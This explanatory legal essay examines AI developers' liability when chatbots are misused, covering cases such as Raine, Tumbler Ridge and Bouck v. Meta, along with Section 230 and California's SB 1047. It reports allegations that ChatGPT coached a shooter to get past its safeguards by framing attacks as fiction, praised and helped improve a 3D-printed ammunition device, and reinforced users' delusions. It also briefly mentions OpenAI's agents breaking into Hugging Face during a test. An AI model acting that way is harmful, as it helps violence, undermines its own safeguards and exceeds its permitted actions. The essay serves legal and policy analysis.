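Victims sometimes accuse a developer of aiding and abetting the user, a more serious accusation than carelessness. The leading modern case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their services to recruit and raise money but did too little to stop it.

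The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in another person's wrongdoing. ISIS had used services open to almost everyone, and the companies' recommendation systems had treated its posts much like any other content. The companies had not encouraged the attack or given ISIS special help. The court was reluctant to hold a communications provider liable merely for failing to remove customers it knew were behaving badly.

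*Taamneh* helps AI developers, since ChatGPT is also open to almost everyone. But the family's claim rested on a federal statute about aiding terrorism, so the decision does not directly control a negligence claim under state law. The facts may also differ, because Twitter did not write ISIS's messages, while a chatbot can write an answer tailored to one attacker's plan. A user may tell a chatbot plainly that they intend to kill someone, in a message no employee ever reads, and judges have hardly begun to decide whether the company then "knows" about it.

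An older case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), shows that a supplier of information can be liable. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man followed its advice when he murdered three people. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue for aiding and abetting and rejected the publisher's free-speech defence. But Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. Plaintiffs would find it very hard to prove similar intent by a company that trains its model to refuse such requests.

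### *Raine v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit over a user's own death brought the misuse defence into public view. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market.

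In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. To the extent that the death could be attributed to any cause, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It cited terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

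The word "misuse" serves a different purpose here than in the argument that the law should pursue criminals. Adam was the injured person, and there is no wrongdoer whom his parents could sue instead. OpenAI was raising a standard defence about causation and shared fault. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, though with exceptions, which supports that defence. The claim that the use was unforeseeable is less convincing, because OpenAI had built safeguards for conversations about suicide.

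A California judge has grouped *Raine* with other suits. The Superior Court of California's order on coordinating them, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists several from San Francisco alone. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs. Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, which is the central question in the cases.

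The closest thing to a precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The judge also let claims proceed against Google as an alleged component supplier, which matters to developers whose models run inside other companies' products. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable.

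### The Adams murder-suicide

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of her estate, First County Bank, sued OpenAI that December. According to Courthouse News, the bank says ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built it into a world of conspiracies against him. Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit about three weeks later, alleging that the killings would not have happened without his relationship with the chatbot.

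The two suits concern the same conversations, but Soelberg and Adams were in different legal positions. Soelberg was a user who had accepted OpenAI's terms, and the company can argue that his own acts caused his death. Adams was a bystander who neither misused ChatGPT nor agreed to limit OpenAI's liability, so the company must rely on her son's crime as the intervening act. Her estate can respond that when a chatbot confirms a user's delusion about someone, an attack on that person is a foreseeable result.

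The first reported ruling for or against OpenAI was procedural. In March 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate or suspend it while the state case proceeded. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. The state case depends on whether ChatGPT contributed to the murder, while the federal one depends on whether it contributed to the suicide. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* gives the background to both suits. The Adams case is now part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, and neither court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

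### Tumbler Ridge

The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting test more directly what a developer must do when it learns that a user may be dangerous. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims after survivors joined the earlier plaintiffs. The government of British Columbia sued separately on 21 September 2026.

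According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The province wants money for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The survivors' and families' claims include aiding and abetting, so the reasoning in *Taamneh* may matter to them.

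Other allegations concern what ChatGPT told the attacker. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a report in the magazine *Mother Jones* that the chatbot advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It reportedly also praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later suggested improvements.

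OpenAI first responded that the cases belonged in Canada. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that courts in British Columbia are "best suited" to questions about local policing, mental health care and gun rules. The witnesses and records are also there. The choice of country could affect how much money is at stake, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

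The company then disputed the claims on their merits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued it had no legal duty to tell the police and does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". It accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and said ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also disputes that updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to get. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), the company says the attacker complained about the new model and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

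OpenAI has a strong defence to the claim that it should have called the police, because its position differs from a therapist's. A therapist treats a limited number of patients, knows them and is trained to judge danger. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction or say alarming things they do not mean, and a broad duty to report them would greatly reduce their privacy. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI's staff had already examined this account and discussed whether to call the police. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so, though an apology does not establish a legal duty.

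The same defence is much weaker against the claim that ChatGPT helped. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's product helped the attacker, and a company can owe a duty not to assist someone carelessly even if it has no special relationship with them. The 1,800 refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected dangerous requests from the same person. A jury could hold that against OpenAI if the company did too little in response. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the help made a difference to the attack.

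By early December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had apparently not decided whether to dismiss the suits or send them to Canada. In her latest known ruling, on 3 December, she rejected OpenAI's request to seal all the chat logs and ordered most of them released, but allowed narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that a federal law on the privacy of electronic communications applied to ChatGPT. The ruling will let the public compare both sides' descriptions with what ChatGPT wrote, but it does not decide who is liable.

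### Other attacks and threats

OpenAI has used a similar defence in Florida. The widow of a man killed in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The company argues that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the company's request to dismiss the case.

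The claim that OpenAI could not have known is probably stronger in Florida than in Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had reviewed the account. But if courts base a developer's duty on what its employees actually knew, it may have a reason to look less closely. Courts could avoid this by asking what a reasonable developer would have noticed.

One alleged victim obtained a court order before any further harm occurred. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. The temporary order does not establish that OpenAI would owe damages, but it does show that a developer can suspend a known user's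 account with little effort.

A developer's best legal defences may not help if a state sues it for deception instead. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They cite violence by users, bad medical and tax advice, and guardrails that are easy to evade. A state that can prove OpenAI's claims were misleading may be able to win penalties without proving that the company was legally responsible for a particular user's crime.

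### When there is no misuser to blame

California's suit of November 2026 is different because the alleged attackers were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI built the agents, set the test and ran the computers. No customer told the agents to hack Hugging Face, and no criminal got past the safeguards, so OpenAI cannot use the intervening-act defence in its usual form.

OpenAI can still contest whether it was careless, whether the break-in was foreseeable and whether the laws California relies on cover what happened. Its public complaint that the state has singled it out over an industry-wide problem may not help much in court, because common problems are usually foreseeable and courts can find a whole industry's practice careless. The October suits by the other states also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa's includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

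California's AB 316, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026, limits the defences available when a plaintiff says that an AI system caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A business that deploys an AI agent therefore cannot avoid a claim by saying that the agent made the decision.

AB 316 does not impose strict liability. It expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so OpenAI could still argue in a case like Tumbler Ridge that the attacker was to blame. The law matters most for malfunctions and accidents in testing. Even in those cases, it is unclear how far the law applies when a state sues, because the text refers to harm to "the plaintiff" and the direct victim of the July break-in was Hugging Face.

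### What contracts can change

Developers also try to limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped what it would owe a user at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone who had paid $20 a month throughout that period, the cap would be $240. Terms like these also disclaim warranties and prohibit harmful uses, and the company can cite them when a user breaks the rules.

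Such clauses are most useful in disputes between a developer and its customers, but even there they have limits. California law does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. A minor can also usually cancel a contract, which may weaken OpenAI's reliance on its terms in *Raine*. In most misuse cases, the victim never agreed to the clauses at all. Neither Suzanne Adams nor the patients in the hospital example could lose a claim because someone else accepted the terms.

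A contract can still determine who ultimately pays. Under an **indemnity**, one party promises to cover another's legal losses. OpenAI's 2023 business terms required customers to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from the applications they built. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay a victim $5 million over such an application, it could try to recover the money from the customer. But a startup might go bankrupt first, and OpenAI would then have to cover the loss itself.

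Several developers have volunteered to take on some of their customers' legal risk from copyright claims. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each offered to defend certain business customers if a copyright owner sued them over a model's output, and Anthropic announced a similar promise that December. The offers came with conditions. Microsoft, for example, required customers to use its built-in filters and excluded those who deliberately tried to infringe.

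These indemnities show that developers will accept some of the legal risk from other people's use of their models when doing so helps sell the models, but that does not mean they could easily do the same for violent misuse. A customer worried about copyright can ask for protection before signing a contract, but the future victim of an attack cannot bargain, and the possible losses are much harder to limit. Microsoft's conditions still resemble a negligence rule in one respect, because they protect customers who took specified precautions and leave deliberate wrongdoers to pay.

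## Does Section 230 protect developers whose models are misused?

Section 230 probably doesn't protect a developer if the complaint is about something the model wrote. This section of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. It covers only information that comes from somebody else, and a chatbot composes its own answers. If it did cover those answers, a developer could defeat many misuse suits without arguing about whether it had been careless. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have applied Section 230 to a chatbot's answers, and developers have seldom invoked it.

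### How the law works

Under subsection (c)(1), a court may not treat a company that provides an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An early case shows how strong this protection is. In 1995 an anonymous user of AOL, an internet service, posted adverts for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The adverts gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, and he received death threats. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue AOL for leaving the adverts up, even though he had complained to it.

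Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking. Its protection also depends on who created the information. The U.S. Code (2017) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because of the words "in part", more than one party can be responsible for the same text, and a company that helped to create it can lose its protection.

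Almost every website helps users create content, if only by giving them a box to type in, so courts ask whether the company made a **material contribution**, meaning that it contributed to what allegedly makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website for finding flatmates required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. A federal appeals court refused to protect those questions, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but protected a blank box where users could write whatever they liked. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the same court protected Yelp's star ratings, which the company calculated from its users' scores.

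### Answers, posts and quotations

To use Section 230 against the patients in the hospital example, the developer would have to show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the patients seek to hold it liable as the publisher or speaker of information, and that somebody else provided that information.

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) say Section 230's definition of an "interactive computer service" almost certainly covers AI services offered online but may not cover a model that runs offline on someone's own device. Some open-weight models might therefore fall outside Section 230.

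The second point depends on how the patients frame their claim. If they complain that the developer left a known jailbreak open, they can argue that their case is about a badly designed product, not publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a crash at more than 100 miles an hour. Section 230 did not apply because the parents' claim was about the feature's design.

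The developer would most likely fail on the third point because the user only asked for a way to disable the network, and the model wrote the instructions. The developer would have a better argument if the user had supplied the harmful part. If someone pastes in a libellous paragraph and asks the model to correct the spelling, for example, the corrections add nothing libellous. But if the user asks for more accusations and the model invents some, the model has contributed the unlawful content.

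Suppose instead that a user asks ChatGPT for a false story about a neighbour and posts it on Facebook. Section 230 would normally protect Facebook, because the story came from someone else, but it would not protect OpenAI merely because a user posted it. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) uses the social network X to show that one company can be in both positions. Users post fake videos on X and then ask Grok, a chatbot from X's sister company xAI, whether the videos are real. The company is a host when it carries the video, but Grok's reply is new material. Similarly, according to Henderson and colleagues, a website that runs other companies' models is probably protected, but the developer of the model may not be.

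Section 230 most easily protects the developer of a model that only quotes other people's text. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google over a search result that seemed to connect him with a crime against a child because Google's automatic extract ran together text about two unrelated court cases. A federal appeals court held that Google was protected because all the words came from someone else's page. But a company can still be responsible for a quotation if it presents the quotation in a way that changes its meaning. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things *not* to do.

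Many chatbots now search the web and summarise what they find, which falls somewhere between quoting and writing. If a chatbot copies a published recipe for a poison word for word, the developer has a fairly good Section 230 defence. If it combines five sources into a plan that suits one user's kitchen and budget, the defence is much weaker, even if every fact was already online.

### Does a chatbot create anything?

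Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI "generates poetry" and "generates polemics", and that such content would go beyond choosing or digesting other people's material and so would not be protected. He was working through a lawyer's argument and added "let's assume that's right", though people often cite the remark as his opinion. The court decided the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

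Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have been more definite. Cox said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to the magazine Reason. Courts do not have to follow what legislators say decades after passing a law, but Cox's reading fits the law's words "in whole or in part".

The lawyer Jess Miers argued the opposite in a 2023 article, on the grounds that a model's output derives from its training data and the user's prompt, both of which come from other people. A related argument is that a model treats every prompt the same way, and that courts have protected "neutral tools" before. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke, who thought courts might accept this reasoning, although he believed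 the text of the law weighed against it.

The argument from training data would apply equally to human authors, who also learn from what they have read, yet nobody thinks that makes their books someone else's information. Accepting it would also leave some victims with nobody to sue. A victim of misuse could at least sue the user, but if ChatGPT invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the user may have asked an innocent question, and no earlier author wrote the accusation. The law professor Eugene Volokh warned that immunity in such a case would "completely cut off any recourse" for the victim.

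Henderson and colleagues reject both blanket immunity and a blanket rule against it, and worry about what each would encourage developers to do. A company that pays contractors to write good answers for a model to learn from is contributing more of its own content, which weakens its claim to be passing on other people's words, while a company that repeats whatever it finds online might keep its protection. That would be a perverse result, because Congress passed Section 230 partly so that services would not be punished for trying to remove bad material. They suggest a safe harbour for developers that follow best practices. Their concern is most serious for search tools. A chatbot that writes new attack instructions probably has no protection to begin with, so its developer would gain little by leaving out safeguards.

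### Altman and the Senate

When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether OpenAI claimed that Section 230 protected it. Altman said it did not, and that he thought Section 230 was the wrong framework for AI and wanted to work with Congress on a new one. When Graham asked whether people harmed by AI should be able to sue the company that made it, Altman said that companies should have clear responsibility.

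Senator Josh Hawley then proposed a federal law that would let people harmed by AI sue its developers. Altman seemed surprised and asked, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley replied that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but that no federal law guaranteed that victims could sue. Altman said he thought people could already sue under other laws, and that clearer laws would be good. He did not say whether a developer should pay when a user commits a crime with its model.

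A month later, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed Section 230's protection against claims involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. This wording was so broad that a social network might have lost its protection for a user's libellous post if the user had polished it with the network's own AI writing tool. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, which blocked the request. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

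Later proposals go further. In December 2025 Graham and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 altogether after two years. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft of a broad AI bill that also included a repeal. Neither appears to have passed. A repeal would greatly affect companies that host other people's posts, but it might change little for chatbot developers if courts conclude that Section 230 never covered them.

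In March 2026, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, points out that such a rule would protect developers without anyone having to decide what Section 230 means.

### What companies have argued in court

AI developers have mostly not relied on Section 230. OpenAI did not use it in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement. The company won in May 2025 on ordinary defamation law. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains that the Georgia court thought ChatGPT's warnings would keep a reasonable reader from taking the claim as fact. Character.AI did not use Section 230 in *Garcia* either. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the case against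 the company, told Nolan that this was a kind of recognition that the defence was probably not valid.

Tran suggests a more tactical reason, which is that a company that can win on other grounds has little reason to risk a ruling that Section 230 does not cover AI. OpenAI has not given up the defence entirely. Its November 2025 answer in *Raine* listed Section 230 among the reasons the family's claims should fail. That is hard to reconcile with what Altman told Graham, although defendants routinely list every available defence to keep the right to use it later.

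Meta has tested the law more directly in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case brought by investors who lost money in a penny-stock fraud after seeing adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The adverts appeared to show well-known business figures, such as Kevin O'Leary of the television programme *Shark Tank*, promoting an investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The investors said that the fraudsters had used Meta's own generative AI to produce some of the text and images. Developers say they should not be liable for this kind of downstream misuse.

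In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, he accepted that Meta's tool would not have produced the false statements without "inspiration from the scammers", but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit about similar adverts. The plaintiffs there complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, and Section 230 protects companies that distribute what others have written.

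Two other parts of the *Bouck* ruling could help victims of misuse. The judge said the investors did not need a special relationship with Meta to sue for negligence, because they alleged that Meta had done more than "sit idle". He also rejected Meta's argument that it could not have known about the fraud because software had reviewed the adverts. An AI developer might make the same argument about a dangerous conversation that no employee read. Goldman, a law professor, considers the judge's discussion of what a machine can "know" superficial, and other courts may want a better explanation.

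Seeborg still dismissed the investors' case in June because, if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. In July another ruling in the same federal district ended two similar cases for the same reason. *Bouck* is therefore a trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and it does not bind other courts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), published that August, still described the use of Section 230 for generative AI products as a question courts had not settled.

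Even a good Section 230 defence now protects companies less in some federal courts. Companies value the defence largely because it can end a case before they have to hand over documents or prepare for trial. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects the defence. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will face long and costly lawsuits as a result. The decision does not control procedure in state courts, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are.

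### Free speech as a substitute

Developers have turned to the First Amendment instead, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. In *Garcia*, Character.AI's developer argued that its chatbot's words were speech and that its users had a right to receive them. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But in May 2025 she refused to dismiss the case on this ground, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of model behind most chatbots.)

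The judge said only that she was not prepared to call chatbot output speech at that stage, and a fuller record might have changed her mind. The parties settled before an appeals court could consider the question.

The two defences are hard to combine because the First Amendment argument is strongest if the developer presents the model's answers as its own expression, but Section 230 requires the information to be someone else's. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and therefore refused to protect them under Section 230. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that the app had recommended to her. A developer can partly avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character.AI did.

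If courts do treat chatbot answers as speech, developers could cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable for errors in an encyclopedia of mushrooms after two people relied on it and became seriously ill. A victim of misuse could answer that the encyclopedia gave every reader the same information, whereas a chatbot can help one person with a plan they have just described. The victim could also cite the *Hit Man* case, in which the First Amendment did not protect the publisher, though the publisher's concession about intent makes that case unusual.

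## What did companies object to in SB 1047?

Trade groups and investors said that SB 1047, a California bill, would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. OpenAI said that the federal government, rather than states, should regulate frontier models. Anthropic asked the state to interfere less before harm occurred, but to hold developers responsible if poor safety plans contributed to a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), a comparison of versions, lists ten rounds of amendments between those dates. Some of the best-known objections concern wording that legislators later removed.

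### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Wiener said in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet used that much computing power.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

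Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, equally damaging crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, and other harms of similar severity. The hospital attack described earlier, with losses of $40 million, would have counted only if a court considered thirty injured patients "mass casualties", a term the bill did not define. Most of the shootings, poisonings and suicides in the current lawsuits would probably not have counted as critical harm.

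The words "materially enable" extended the bill to misuse. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the terrorist causes the deaths, but the model may have materially enabled them. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That exclusion would have applied to a model that repeated a textbook's description of a virus, but might not have applied to one that worked out why a terrorist's laboratory procedure kept failing. The bill also excluded harm from other software that contained the model, unless the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause that harm.

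The bill required developers to consider copies of their models that other people changed, including by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new model and took on the duties for it. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over copies that people had changed less.

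Read literally, however, the definition of those copies included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a criminal's $5,000 modification might not have counted. This was probably a drafting mistake. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

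Under SB 1047, only California's attorney general could sue a developer for a violation that endangered the public. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $200 million of computing costs, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. The penalties would have gone into a state enforcement fund. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

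The bill left victims' existing rights to sue in place, and a breach could have helped them prove negligence, but it gave them no new right to sue. It also barred developers from using their terms of service to pass liability under the bill on to customers, so an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's business terms would not have applied to that liability.

### How the liability terms changed

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was much harder to comply with. Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. A capability was hazardous if people could use it to cause a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. A developer that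 could not rule this out could still train the model, but only with extra safeguards.

Legislators renamed this test in the spring and dropped it in June. The new version required a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, the negligence standard.

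| Term | February 2024 | June and July 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Link between model and harm | The harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model | Causing or enabling | Causing or materially enabling |
| Cost threshold for a new model | None | Over $100 million | Over $100 million |
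| Cost threshold for a fine-tuned model | None | None | Over $10 million |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Perjury | No mention of perjury |
| Civil penalties | No harm required | No harm required | Only after harm, or for an imminent threat to public safety |

Most of these changes favoured developers, but two did not. The February version allowed preventive court orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final version dropped this condition, so the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was in immediate danger. It also allowed punitive damages, which the February version had not mentioned.

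The final bill was less clear about whether victims would receive any of the money. The February version allowed damages "to persons aggrieved", while the final one listed only "monetary damages" and didn't specify who would get them.

### Should the state have pursued misusers instead?

Throughout the campaign, opponents argued that the law should pursue the people who misuse models. In May, a coalition of trade groups told state senators that the user who intended harm should be liable. In August, eight industry and policy groups asked Newsom to veto the bill because it regulated model development instead of misuse. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, objected to holding a developer liable when someone else misuses its model. Eight members of California's congressional delegation wrote that nobody could reasonably expect developers to control everything their users do.

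In a *Floor Alert* sent to legislators that August, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that a developer would be liable for models built from its own "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties". Someone might, for example, fine-tune a model on weapons data that the original developer had never used. The groups compared this liability to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever put their engine in a dangerous car, and holding them "automatically liable" if somebody did.

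The bill would have applied to misuse, as the groups said, but it would have required reasonable care, not a guarantee. A developer would have owed a penalty only if its own violation caused harm or created an imminent threat. The engine example and Andrew Ng's comparison with electric motors both describe strict liability, which SB 1047 would not have imposed. The groups also complained that the definition of critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, but they did not mention that a campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million.

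The companies had a better point about uncertainty. They asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if the developer could not rule out a catastrophe. It could, because the bill prohibited only an "unreasonable" risk, but the bill set no numerical threshold. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the model's benefits justify that.

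The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, shared some of the concern about fine-tuning. Under the June version, the original developer was responsible for a model's safety until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power needed to train it. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible" and cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on only 50 to 100 examples. Legislators postponed the problem by letting a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027.

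### Would the bill have created new liability?

The startup investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator told founders that the bill would expose them to new liability. In July 2024, Wiener replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that anyone injured by a model of any size could already sue its developer under tort law. By contrast, he wrote, the bill applied only to the largest models and let only the attorney general sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) also lists liability for negligence as existing law.

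Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered in August that existing liability is limited because contracts govern most software use and courts often refuse negligence claims between contracting parties for purely financial losses. This is a good point about disputes with customers, but most victims of a biological attack would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer.

Wiener was therefore right that tort law is broader, but the bill would still have created new liability, as the firms said. It would have added penalties, audits and court orders to existing law without replacing any of it. A developer that already faced negligence suits could also have been sued by the state, which would have had powers that private victims do not have.

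Wiener also understated when the state could act. He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But the text at the time set no such condition for penalties, and Anthropic complained three weeks later that the state could seek large sums when nobody had been hurt. Even the final version did not require a catastrophe, and the state could have sought the full penalty if a developer's violation caused one death.

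The dispute over startups was partly about whether the $100 million threshold excluded them. Wiener said it did. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many startups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that to pay for training. But a company that raises $150 million might divide it among several models, staff and operating costs, without spending $100 million to train any one model.

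The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This was wrong, because the duties applied only to "developers", and a startup that made a small change to someone else's model did not meet the definition. The firm was right that the July version set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and legislators added the $10 million threshold in August.

### Could a developer have gone to prison?

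Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required a senior officer to certify certain facts about a model's risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowing lie, so an honest but mistaken prediction would not be a crime.

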